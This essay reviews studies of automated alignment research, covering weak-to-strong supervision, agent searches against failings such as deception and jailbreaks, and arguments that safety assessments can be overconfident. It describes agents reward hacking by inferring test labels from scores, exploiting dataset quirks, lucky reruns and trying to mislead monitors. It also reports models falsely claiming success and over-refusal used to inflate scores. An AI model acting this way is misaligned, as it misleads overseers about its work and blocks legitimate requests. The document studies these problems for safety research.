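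These results, including a score of 0.94 on a different kind of task, are good evidence that the best method's success was not just due to luck or a quirk in the chat data. Because of the retuning, they test the method's design more than a finished version of it, and if test scores guided the retuning, the results are slightly inflated.

The researchers found that the second method failed on coding because it relied heavily on the strong model's answers before any training, which were much less accurate on code than on mathematics. If the team had held out only the mathematics task, both methods would have passed. Testing on one new dataset can therefore miss a weakness that another would reveal, depending on which abilities the method needs and whether the model has them on that dataset.

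### The attempt on Claude Sonnet 4

The test furthest from the original setting used Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial Anthropic model, with the company's production training infrastructure and a dataset of preferences between chat replies. The team used a method called EM posterior, which had scored 0.78 in the chat search, instead of the 0.97 method. EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical technique that alternates between estimating hidden values, here the correct labels, and refitting a model with those estimates.

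The method starts by asking the strong model, before any training, which of two replies is better. It repeats the question with several wordings and with the replies in both orders, and records how strongly the model prefers either reply. It then estimates how reliable the weak teacher is on each pair from the teacher's confidence, the size and consistency of the strong model's preference, and whether the two models agree. Bayes' rule combines all this into a probability that reply A is better, and the student trains on these probabilities. The student's predictions then help produce a new set of probabilities, and the cycle runs twice.

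When the teacher has chosen reply A, Bayes' rule gives

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = ln( q / (1 − q) ) + ln( t / f ),

where q is the strong model's initial probability that A is better and p is the combined one. The teacher chooses A with probability t when A really is better, and with probability f when B is.

Suppose t is 0.7 and f is 0.4. If q, the strong model's probability that A is better, is 20%, then p is 30% and the method overrules the teacher. If q is 50%, p is 64% and the teacher's choice stands. The method overrules this teacher only when q is below about 36%. If the strong model's probabilities stay close to 50%, the method will therefore leave nearly all the teacher's mistakes in place, and the student will learn little more than it would from the teacher's own labels.

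Wen and colleagues think something like this happened in production. Their best configuration raised the score on held-out data by 0.5 points, within the noise. The strong model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct the labels meaningfully.

They suspect the problem was how they obtained those preferences. They asked the model to answer A or B immediately, in a single token, and used the probabilities it gave the two letters. A model may be able to tell which reply is better even if its first token doesn't reflect that. They didn't try letting the model reason before choosing, or scoring replies by the probability the model gives to a longer continuation, either of which might have produced a stronger signal.

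The coding result makes this explanation more plausible. The second-best method also relied on the strong model's answers before training, and it failed where those answers were poor. Both failures suggest that such methods need a strong model whose initial judgements are accurate and easy to extract. This is a much more specific limitation than a general inability to work outside the laboratory, and a team could check whether its model meets the requirement before starting a training run.

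Accounts of the study often miss that EM posterior, the method tested on Sonnet 4, was not the top method. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the team had tried the agents' "most effective method" on Sonnet 4. Clark (2026) gave the same description in the AI newsletter *Import AI 454*, and The Decoder's article *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* called it the "winning method". But in their technical post, Wen and colleagues identify the method as EM posterior and describe it as one of the top-performing ideas. The popular summary, that a method scored 0.97 in the laboratory and then did nothing in production, combines the results of two methods, and Wen and colleagues report no production test of the one that scored 0.97.

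The two figures are also in different units, since 0.97 is a share of a known gap and 0.5 is a number of points. Without a PGR for the production test, it is unclear how much improvement was available there.

Wen and colleagues don't explain why they picked EM posterior for production, but one reason might be that its extra steps take place only during training, so the finished student runs like any other model. By contrast, a method that scored 0.93 on chat trained 16 copies of the student and combined their answers, showing each copy the replies in both orders. A company would have to run all 16 models every time it used the result. The search rewarded only PGR, so the agents had little reason to avoid this extra computation.

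### Why a shifted test set did not expose the shortcuts

The main argument for wholly new datasets comes from the agents' attempts at reward hacking, which raised the score without progress on the intended problem. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On coding, the team had collected programs from several language models so that no single model's style would reveal the labels. The agents learned to group the programs by the model that had written them, then worked out which groups contained more correct ones.

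Changing the test data often exposes such shortcuts, but Wen and colleagues found that the mathematics and coding methods that exploited patterns in the data also scored well on the out-of-distribution splits. The new problems came from a different competition or were harder, but the model still had to sort solutions into correct and incorrect ones. If the team prepared the solutions for both splits in the same way, the patterns probably carried over.

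The search itself may have favoured shortcuts that also worked on the out-of-distribution split, because the agents' scores came from test data that included it. A shortcut that worked only on the ordinary split would have earned a lower score, so the agents would have had less reason to keep it.

Wen and colleagues concluded that others should test agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. For example, a rule based on the most common answer to a mathematics problem cannot be applied when the task is to compare two chat replies. The new data should come from a different process, so that any flaws differ from those in the original data, but they need not be harder.

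Anthropic met a related problem in its production alignment training. It trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its tests for agentic misalignment (harmful behaviour by a model acting as an agent). Misbehaviour on that test fell, but scores on separate automated audits did not improve. Anthropic considers this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. People chose this training method, so the problem can arise without an automated researcher deliberately looking for loopholes.

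### What the other hacks did to the scores

The agents' hacks included keeping models that had lucky starting points, as described earlier, and working out test labels from the scores the server returned. An agent would change its answer to one test question, leave the others alone and see which answer gave the higher PGR. It did this for the five questions it was least sure about.

On a test set of 1,000 questions, five labels could raise accuracy by at most half a percentage point, but nothing in the scoring system would have stopped an agent from collecting more. The Ladder would block this trick if its margin exceeded the accuracy gained from one question, but not the shortcut based on common answers.

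On the coding task, agents also wrote unit tests and ran the programs to find out which ones worked. This gave them accurate labels without using either the teacher or the student. The score therefore measured how well an agent could test code and provided no information about how to train a model when nobody can check the answers, which was the reason for studying weak-to-strong supervision.

The table shows what should happen to each of these gains in two kinds of held-out test.

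| How the agents raised the score | New examples from the same source | A different kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping models from lucky starting points | Mostly disappears | Disappears |
| Inferring labels from returned scores | Disappears | Disappears |
| Exploiting patterns in the dataset | Remains | Disappears |
| Running programs to find the answers | Remains | Disappears |

Wen and colleagues found that capping submissions suppressed the hacks only when the cap was extremely strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of search. Under any workable limit, the agents budgeted their submissions and kept using the same hacks. None of the researchers had predicted the hacks before running the agents, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic states that the team detected and disqualified the hacked entries, so the known hacks do not explain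 the reported results. The best method also succeeded on mathematics and coding, which is further evidence that its score did not come from an undetected hack.

### Telling a bad method from a poor port

The failure on Sonnet 4 is weaker evidence than the results on new datasets because the team changed the model, the data and the training system all at once, and tried only one method with one way of obtaining the strong model's preferences. The 0.5-point gain is compatible with several explanations. EM posterior may have depended on peculiarities of the small models or the public chat data, it may have been sound but poorly implemented in the new system, or the production setting may have left little room for improvement.

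Wen and colleagues conclude that agents' ideas tend to exploit structures specific to the models and data they were found on. The coding results independently support this, since one method lost half its PGR on coding and the other did harm. But the study cannot show whether success on a new dataset predicts success in production. The method with the best results on new datasets was never tried in production, and the one that was tried has no reported results on new datasets, unless it was the unnamed second-best method.

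A better experiment would test perhaps ten methods in production, including the 0.97 method and some with middling scores. The team would choose them before seeing any transfer results. It could then check whether methods that ranked higher in the search, or did better on mathematics and coding, also gained more in production. Search scores might predict the size of the production gain poorly but still help the team choose which methods to try.

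The experiment would also need two controls. Training Sonnet 4 on the most reliable labels available would show how much room for improvement there was. Porting the best human-tuned method with the same care would show whether the agents' methods transfer less well than human-tuned ones. If neither control produced a gain, the problem would lie in the setting. If both did and the agents' methods didn't, the case against those methods would be much stronger.

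Changing one thing at a time would help the team find which change caused a failure. The team could run the method on a larger open model with the same chat data, then on the small model with production data, and finally on the large model with production data. Before each training run, it could measure how often the strong model's initial preferences are correct and how strong they are. For EM posterior, this would have revealed the weak signal early and let the researchers quickly compare single-token answers with the alternatives they left untried.

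A production test also has to be large enough to detect a small gain. Suppose exactly one of two models is right on 10% of the test questions. Detecting a true difference of 0.5 points with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 31,000 questions. Detecting a difference of one point would take about 7,800. Retraining with the same method from a different starting point also changes the score, so the team would need several runs of each method.

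Even if methods are ported perfectly to the large model, the experiment tests only those that the search found on small models. Wen and colleagues note that ideas involving reinforcement learning or in-context learning, where a model learns from examples in its prompt, mostly failed on the small models but might work on more capable ones. A search on small models would discard such ideas before they could be tested on a large one. The experiment should therefore include a search on the large model itself, like the one Chen and colleagues later ran on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8.

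Testing could be broader, as other research on weak-to-strong supervision shows. In *weak to strong*, a report on open models by the research group EleutherAI, the basic effect appeared consistently across 21 language datasets. The group also tried several modifications to the training, with generally negative results. Only the log-confidence loss, a change to the training objective, showed possible signs of helping consistently. With that many datasets, researchers can tell whether an improvement is general or comes from a few favourable cases, which they cannot do with two new datasets.

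*Trust Functions* (2026) presents a later method that uses the teacher's internal states to predict which of its labels are correct, then trains the student on those labels. On world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, students trained this way matched those trained on correct labels, and sometimes did better. Success on three different kinds of task is encouraging, but the predictors generalised to shifts within a domain, which is weaker than generalising to a new domain.

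Strict rules about held-out data can also cause a team to reject a method that needs adapting. *SoL-Pi* forbids repairing a failed candidate. On Sonnet 4, that rule would have eliminated EM posterior because of a fault that Wen and colleagues attribute to their own port. A team can allow such repairs by developing the port on one set of production data and testing it on another, untouched set.

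## The view that variety during the search produces transfer

A held-out test can reject methods that don't transfer, but it can't help a search find methods that do. Some researchers therefore try to make the search itself favour transfer. They score each method on several benchmarks and reward it only if its scores improve on all of them. A shortcut usually depends on a quirk of one benchmark, and benchmarks built by different teams in different ways should have few quirks in common. A method that does well on all of them has therefore probably improved the underlying behaviour.

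The argument is weakest where the benchmarks share a flaw. Test data from two different splits guided Wen and colleagues' agents, but some of the agents' shortcuts worked on both. A model that refuses every request will look safe on any benchmark that counts only harmful answers. A varied search therefore also needs separate checks for flaws its benchmarks share.

The main evidence for this view comes from Chen and colleagues' work on ten failings of small language models, which they published in August 2026 with the word "reliably" in the title. They dropped that word from the title of the current version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). In its abstract, they write that the methods "largely" preserve general ability, a qualification missing from the original paper.

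### A score that rewards breadth

The ten failings include deception, sycophancy, power seeking and jailbreaks, in which a user disguises a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. For each failing, the researchers picked an open model of two to seven billion parameters with plenty of room to improve, and gave the agents three to five benchmarks to use during the search. The benchmarks for a failing sometimes varied only modestly. For deception, all three were parts of MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure.

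As a formula, the measure described earlier is

headroom closed = (score − baseline) / (best possible score − baseline).

The baseline is the original model's score, and the best possible score is 1. On RAGTruth, a hallucination benchmark, the original model scored 0.577, so a method that raised the score to 0.80 would close 0.223 of the 0.423 headroom, or 53%. A negative figure means the method made the model worse.

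The overall score is the geometric mean of these figures (the nth root of the product of n figures), or zero if any figure is zero or negative. The table compares this score with the arithmetic mean for three imaginary methods on two benchmarks.

| Headroom closed on A | Headroom closed on B | Arithmetic mean | Score in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 42.5% | 20% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
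| 95% | −2% | 46.5% | 0% |

The geometric mean ranks the balanced method first, whereas the arithmetic mean would rank it last. It also changes what an agent should work on next. For the method in the first row, another five points on A would raise the score from 20% to only 20.6%, while another five on B would raise it to 28.3%.

A real case from the sycophancy search shows the same effect. In one run, the researchers limited agents to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The best method closed 37.0% of the headroom on a benchmark of the feedback models give users, but only 1.1% on another benchmark, ELEPHANT, and scored 4.5% overall. When agents could use any training technique, the best method closed 67.7% and 33.3% on the two benchmarks and scored 26.4% overall.

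Under this rule, a method that slightly improves the model can easily score zero. The benchmarks have about 200 test examples on average, so the method's measured result on one of them may fall slightly below the baseline by chance. This matters less for methods with large gains, which are the ones a search is likely to report.

The need for breadth shaped the winning method against deception. The target model, Gemma-2-2B, would state a fact correctly when asked plainly but go along with a falsehood under pressure. The method trains the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to the plain question. It also trains the model to correct a false statement planted in a passage, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, before continuing. This could teach the model to contradict whatever it reads, so the method adds otherwise identical passages containing true statements,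 which the model should continue without correction. Further examples train it to keep obeying harmless formatting instructions. The method closed 82% of the headroom.

### What the agents could see

The agents knew which benchmarks they were working against and the original model's score on each. They did not see the test examples, and the evaluator returned only aggregate scores. They were told that a separate benchmark would test whether the results generalised, but not which one. Its data belonged to a different user account, and file permissions stopped the agents from reading it.

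Agents also had to submit a trained model instead of a list of answers. Wen and colleagues' agents had inferred test labels from the scores, which is much harder to do with a model because the agent would have to change the model's answer to one question the agent had never seen without changing its other answers.

The model that checked the code before each training run rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. After the runs, Chen and colleagues used AI monitors to search the full records for cheating and flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent had rerun the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the monitor. Some methods fell into more than one group. One flagged method, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked,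 reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the flagged methods became a reported result.

The 2.4% covers only the cheating that the monitors detected. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitors caught most cheating, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to mention its misbehaviour in its written reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

### How to choose the held-out benchmark

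Chen and colleagues set two rules for the held-out benchmark. The first is that it must test the same mechanism as the search benchmarks. A model that lies under pressure has a different problem from one that lies on instruction, and a fix for one may not fix the other. If the search targeted lying under pressure and the held-out benchmark tested lying on instruction, a failure would show only that the two problems differ.

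The second rule is that the held-out benchmark must come from a different distribution, so that a method can't pass by fitting the material used in the search. The benchmark can differ in scenario, domain or task format.

| Failing | Benchmarks in the search | Held-out benchmark | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power seeking | Text-adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, and InstrumentalEval | Other games from MACHIAVELLI | Scenario |
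| Privacy violation | ConfAIde, PrivacyLens and part of PrivaCI-Bench | PrivaCI-Bench cases under the EU's data protection law | Scenario |
| Hallucination | RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact | SummEdits, on whether a summary fits its source | Domain |
| Concealing uncertainty | Three benchmarks, including AbstentionBench | Science questions from SciQ | Domain |
| Prompt injection | Open-Prompt-Injection and Tensor Trust | InjecAgent, in which the model uses tools | Domain and format |

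Success on InjecAgent is better evidence that a method works in general than success on new games from MACHIAVELLI. The new games have the same makers, format and scoring as the games used in the search, so they could also share a flaw with them. InjecAgent differs from the benchmarks used in its search in much more than its examples.

The first rule makes the test fairer but narrows the conclusion. A method that passes has reduced lying under pressure in new situations, but the model may still lie when instructed to. The researchers also have to decide where one mechanism ends and another begins. If they define a mechanism so narrowly that it includes little beyond what the search covered, nearly every method will seem to transfer.

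### From selection set to final test

The researchers used the held-out benchmark to choose which of the top three methods on each leaderboard to test further, which made it a selection set. If the three methods were equally good and each score had a random error of 3.5 points, which is typical of 200 yes-or-no questions, the highest score would be about 3 points too high on average.

That error is small, but it is easy to avoid reporting it as a gain, and Chen and colleagues did so in two ways. For the claim about held-out benchmarks, they used the method that scored best in the search, without looking at its held-out score. For the chosen method, they relied on Petri, which they had not used in the search or the choice.

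Petri's auditing model works from a description of the failing. For jailbreaks, it makes a clearly harmful request under a disguise it invents, such as a role-play or a claim of authority. A judge then rates the worst behaviour anywhere in the conversation from 1 to 10. For jailbreaks, 1 means a clear refusal, and 8 or more means concrete help with the harmful request. The conversations share no scenarios or format with the benchmarks, so Petri is a more distant test than most of the held-out benchmarks.

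Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran the conversations and judged them, so the audit will miss any type of scenario it does not generate and any type of misbehaviour it does not recognise. A second auditor from a different developer would reduce this risk.

### Results on ten failings

On the search benchmarks, the winning methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the headroom. On the held-out benchmarks, they beat the original model for all ten failings. If the methods had no real effect there and each comparison were equally likely to go either way, this would happen about once in a thousand times. However, a method could lose most of its gain and still beat the original model.

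In the Petri audits, the chosen methods made the models safer for almost every failing and conversation length. The audits used conversations of one, three and five turns, so the improvement wasn't limited to single-turn conversations.

The researchers then applied each chosen method to a larger model, and the held-out gains persisted for all ten failings. The often-quoted figure of 4.7 times larger is the biggest increase, from about 3 billion parameters to 14 billion in the power-seeking test. For six of the ten failings, the larger model was at most about twice the size of the original. Four of the ten tests also switched model families, such as from Llama to Phi, which makes it less likely that the methods depended on one family's quirks. In Petri audits, the larger models were at least as safe as their originals.

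Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to write down each idea. The agents' best method scored higher on all seven failings the researchers worked on, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake them. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts. The comparison also uses the search benchmarks, so it gives little indication of whose methods transfer better.

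### Searching on one benchmark

These results could also have a simpler explanation, that methods for reducing these failings tend to transfer however they are found. To test whether variety mattered, Chen and colleagues repeated the prompt-injection search with only one benchmark, Open-Prompt-Injection. The winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark. They also tried it on two tests from Tensor Trust, which collects attacks from an online game. It made the model worse on one, closing −11.9% of the headroom, and barely changed it on the other, closing 2.0%.

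The chart of these results includes a third unseen benchmark, InjecAgent, which Chen and colleagues do not mention in their text. The same method closed 69.4% of the headroom there, almost as much as on the benchmark it was optimised for. Training on one benchmark therefore did produce transfer in this case, but the transfer was erratic.

InjecAgent was also the held-out benchmark for prompt injection in the main experiment. If the researchers had relied on it to check the single-benchmark search, they would have approved a method that made the model easier to attack in another way. The main experiment's success on InjecAgent is weaker evidence that variety produces transfer, because a search without variety succeeded there too.

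The researchers repeated the test on jailbreaks at a larger scale. Three teams of eight agents worked against one benchmark each: HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. Together they proposed 1,188 methods and trained and scored 453, and 405 of those passed the gates. Each team scored roughly 150 methods, about as many as in the searches with several benchmarks, so a shorter search can't explain the difference in results.

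Each team did well on its own benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. The researchers then tested each team's winner on three benchmarks the team had not used. For every team, the average change was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each winner improved results on one of these benchmarks and worsened them on the other two.

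This comparison is the best evidence for the view, because the teams differed only in the benchmark they used, and none of their winners transferred on average. It does not show how much variety is enough, since it compares one benchmark with three to five. It also does not separate the effect of using several benchmarks from that of requiring progress on every one. A search that used the same benchmarks but scored candidates by their arithmetic mean would help to distinguish the two.

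Chen and colleagues recommend searching on as many benchmarks as possible, because it is hard to predict which ones will lead to general methods. But each benchmark used in the search leaves one fewer for testing the result. If there are five good benchmarks for a particular failing and the search uses four, only one is left for testing, and the InjecAgent result shows how misleading a single benchmark can be.

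### Whether a higher search score means a safer model

If variety during the search makes the search score reflect real improvement, methods with higher scores should also do better in audits. Chen and colleagues tested this for two failings by auditing methods from different parts of the leaderboard, using 100 conversations per method. They included only methods that had passed the capability gate and improved scores on every search benchmark. The table gives the average Petri ratings, where lower is safer.

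| Place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The search score was useful for telling poor methods from decent ones, but differences in score above the median mattered little. For prompt injection, the median method gained 6.2 points and the winner gained 6.6. For deception, the winner was no better than the median method. The worst deception method made the model significantly less honest than it was originally, even though it had slightly improved every benchmark in the search.

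The researchers offer three possible explanations. There may be a limit to how much general improvement the search benchmarks can produce. Small models trained for half an hour may have little room left to improve. Or the gains may continue, but too slowly to detect with four methods per failing. Some of the winner's lead over the median method could also be luck.

A separate experiment suggests that the search score can also be a poor guide when comparing strong methods. Chen and colleagues reran two searches with a rule that an AI judge had to find each proposal surprising. For sycophancy, the winner with the rule closed 34% of the headroom and the winner without it closed 23%, but the winner with the rule did worse in the Petri audit, where it was hardly better than the original model. For power seeking, both winners closed 41%, but the one found with the rule was far safer in the audit.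 These results could be partly chance, because each failing had only one search with the rule and one without. They still show that two methods can score the same on several varied benchmarks and behave very differently elsewhere.

Variety in the tests seems to help more than variety in the ideas. In most of the ten searches, the agents settled on one family of methods, and 98% of the sycophancy proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In another experiment on jailbreaks, the researchers started each of five agents from a different human idea. The agents' proposals were more diverse at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and the final scores were no higher. Those scores came from the search benchmarks, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect on transfer.

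The flattening above the median suggests auditing several good methods instead of only the top one. The audit would then be a selection set, so a team running such a search would need a separate final test.

### Gates against side effects

The same undesirable change can raise scores on several benchmarks, so a higher average doesn't rule it out. The gates are meant to catch such changes. In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues tested general ability with 300 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions. They rejected a method if its 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's.

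This gate is lenient, because at these sample sizes it rejects a method only if a score falls by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them. The method for reward hacking also lost 10.0 points in mathematics. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that passing the gate rules out a collapse in ability but does not show that ability is unchanged.

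The falls are too consistent to dismiss as noise, since ten falls out of ten are as unlikely to be chance as ten successes out of ten on the held-out benchmarks. The gate also misses real losses because it checks whether confidence intervals overlap. If a model follows 60% of 200 prompts correctly, its confidence interval extends about 6.8 points in each direction, so two such intervals stop overlapping only when the scores differ by about 13.6 points. A standard test for a difference between two independent scores would detect a gap of about 9.6 points. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt would usually be more sensitive still and would need no extra data.

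Making a model refuse more requests is an easier way to raise its score on a jailbreak benchmark than making it safer. In the single-benchmark searches on jailbreaks, methods that failed the gate for over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) closed 80.1% of the headroom on HarmBench and 95.2% on StrongREJECT. Methods that passed closed 28.6% and 43.1%. One rejected method produced a model that complied with only 6% of harmless requests, when the gate required 58%.

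Over-refusal became the main obstacle when Chen and colleagues moved to larger models. Twelve agents worked for seven days on GLM-4-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with 72 billion. Both groups had to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once, including deception, encouragement of self-harm and harassment. The search score for each submission came from 548 Petri conversations.

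The researchers took the geometric mean of the headroom closed on the behaviours that improved, then multiplied it by the share of the ten behaviours that improved. An ordinary geometric mean would not have worked because the original models were already close to the best rating on most of the ten, so a method could easily fail to improve one behaviour and score zero overall. With the adjusted score, a method that closed 40% of the headroom on five behaviours and none on the others would score 20, the same as one that closed 20% on all ten.

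They also added four gates, each of which compares the trained model with the original one and allows for measurement error.

| Unwanted way to raise the score | What the gate measures |
|---|---|
| Refusing more requests | A judge's rating of unjustified refusals |
| Recognising the test and behaving well only there | A judge's rating of how openly the model shows that it suspects a test |
| Producing incoherent text, which a judge will find harmless | The share of conversations with only very short or very repetitive replies |
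| Improving some behaviours at the expense of others | Whether any of the ten ratings has become significantly worse |

The best submission for the 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.02, but the over-refusal gate rejected it. The best one to pass every gate scored 21.61. The rejected model was safer on nine of the ten behaviours, often by a wide margin. For example, it closed 57.8% of the headroom on self-harm, against 13.3% for the accepted model. Over-refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections. Without the over-refusal gate, the reported improvement would have been more than twice as large, but the winning model would have been less useful.

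The regression gate rejected far fewer submissions, two for the smaller of these models and none for the larger. The ten behaviours seldom conflicted, but all ten scores could rise if the model refused more. Adding an eleventh kind of harm would not have solved this, because refusing more would probably have raised the score for that harm too.

The winners of both searches only just passed the over-refusal gate. On a scale where 1 means no unjustified refusals, the original 32-billion-parameter model scored 1.011 and the accepted one 1.047. The limit was 1.024, but the gate rejected a model only if its whole confidence interval was above the limit, and the accepted model's interval began at 1.024. The accepted model probably refuses slightly more than the original. A search that makes hundreds of submissions will tend to find models that barely pass a gate or pass it by luck. The gates were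 part of these searches, so the gate results need a fresh test as much as the scores do.

The over-refusal ratings also come from the audit conversations, in which another model tries to provoke bad behaviour. These conversations might not reveal that a model has become too cautious with ordinary users. A separate set of everyday requests would test for this.

### Searching on a production model

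Wen and colleagues applied a method developed on small models to Claude Sonnet 4 and found no significant gain. Chen and colleagues avoided this transfer between models by running a search directly on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some initial training relevant to alignment but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The agent running the search was Claude Sonnet 5, which scores slightly lower than Opus 4.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability. The researchers wanted to know whether a model could help align a more capable successor.

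The agent could create training data but not change the training technique. It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. It had to reduce all ten failings together. Gates rejected any data that made the model worse on one of them, more likely to refuse harmless requests, or better at recognising tests. The winning dataset had about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public datasets. It closed 65% of the safety gap in the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had full alignment training.

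These two numbers are less comparable than they look. Petri audits both guided the search and supplied the reported result, so 65% is the highest of more than 50 search scores. In the experiments on small models, Petri could serve as a final test because the search had never used it. In this case, a final test would need a different evaluation that the search had not used.

Anthropic describes the winning data as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, but that procedure has to cover much more than these ten failings. Anthropic also notes that the failings in the study are narrow compared with those that matter in production, and gives political bias as an example of one it didn't measure. The experiment does show that a search on a large model can make substantial progress on the audit that guides it, which was not obvious from the work on small models.

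### What the tests did not cover

None of these experiments tested whether the improvements survive further training. Developers often use reinforcement learning to make a model better at tasks such as programming, and this could weaken or undo an earlier change in behaviour. A simple test would be to take a model that a search had improved, train it further on unrelated tasks, and repeat the audit. The original model would need the same extra training for comparison, because that training could itself make either model more or less safe.

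The approach also needs several sound benchmarks for the same failing. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three case studies at the organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that the metrics agents optimise often fail to capture the intent of an alignment task. Using several metrics helps only if they fail in different ways. Some failings are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automating alignment research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken case that a model is safe.

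## The view that some research cannot be vouched for by measurable tests

All three views so far assume that somebody can score research results. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, disputes this for much of alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. The paper argues that automated research could lead people to trust a dangerous model even if every agent tries to help.

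### From unscorable tasks to an overconfident verdict

The paper considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to align the next. Agents and people study the successor together and produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the successor is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If that probability is high enough, the developers deploy the successor and use it to help align the following generation. Bowkis and colleagues worry that the programme could fail while appearing to succeed, whereas everyone would know if it simply found no way to align the successor.

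The argument distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have answers that experts can check and agree on. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria, though many are still easy to judge. Nobody can define exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but people recognise one reliably. The difficulty arises with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is also systematically wrong, such as deciding how much evidence an honesty test on a small model provides about a larger one.

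Many tasks in alignment research can't be vouched for by measurable tests because researchers can't directly measure the outcome they care about. Researchers who want a more capable model can train it, measure its capabilities and adjust. Alignment researchers can't safely put a suspect model in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they measure substitutes, such as behaviour in staged scenarios, and then have to judge what the results show.

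The next step in the argument is that errors of judgement go unnoticed. Human scientists make them too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Physics recovered because later experiments exposed the mistake, but an over-optimistic safety assessment may be exposed only when the system is deployed.

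Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to spot than people's. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. They produce more work than people can read carefully, and they may one day rely on arguments that people can't follow.

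As evidence that current agents err, the paper cites developers' tests on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But the developers could count only the cases they caught. The argument depends on how often nobody notices an error, which is the hardest quantity to measure, and these figures are of little help in estimating it.

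The last step is combining the results. Suppose agents write ten papers, each giving some evidence that the next model isn't scheming. This would be reassuring if the evidence were independent, but if all ten papers assume the same theory of how models behave and that theory is wrong, they fail together. Each paper could be correct within its stated uncertainty while the overall assessment is far too confident. The papers may also be linked by the agents' training data, the reviewers' biases or a common method, and some of these links will be unknown.

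### Five tests with one blind spot

The same problem affects held-out environments. Their data are new, but the people who build them usually expect the same failures as the people who built the search environments, so a failure that nobody thought of will be missing from both. Chen and colleagues even required both kinds of environment to test the same mechanism.

Suppose a method has a flaw, and each of five held-out tests has a 20% chance of missing it. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five tests miss the flaw is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If all five have the same blind spot, that chance is 20%, the same as with a single test.

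Most real cases will lie between these extremes. One simple model says that with probability c the five tests succeed or fail as one, and otherwise they are independent. The chance that all five miss the flaw is then

0.2c + 0.2⁵(1 − c),

and c is also the correlation between the misses of any two tests. The last column of the table assumes that 10% of the methods reaching this stage have the flaw and that methods without it always pass.

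| Correlation c | All five tests miss the flaw | Methods passing all five that have it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.004% |
| 0.05 | 1.0% | 0.11% |
| 0.21 | 4.2% | 0.47% |
| 0.56 | 11.2% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 20% | 2.2% |

Even a correlation of 0.05 makes the tests about 32 times as likely to all miss as independent tests would be. In the worst case, a fully shared blind spot, the tests still reduce the risk from 10% to 2.2%, or one in 46. A team that assumed independence would be overconfident, because it would put the remaining risk at one in 28,000.

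The two larger correlations in the middle of the table come from measurements on AI judges like the one Petri uses. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges, built from five open models with two prompting styles each, choose the better of two responses in 1,133 pairs. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21. With n judges and an average correlation ρ, the effective number of independent judges is

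n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which comes to about 3.5 for this panel. Three stronger judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Using judges from different companies hardly helped, because errors were about as correlated between leading models from different developers as between models from one developer. This matters for audits such as Petri, where adding a second company's model is an obvious safeguard. Mixing strong and weak judges did more, doubling the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8 on the same kind of task. But despite its greater independence, the mixed panel had a less accurate majority vote than the three strongest judges.

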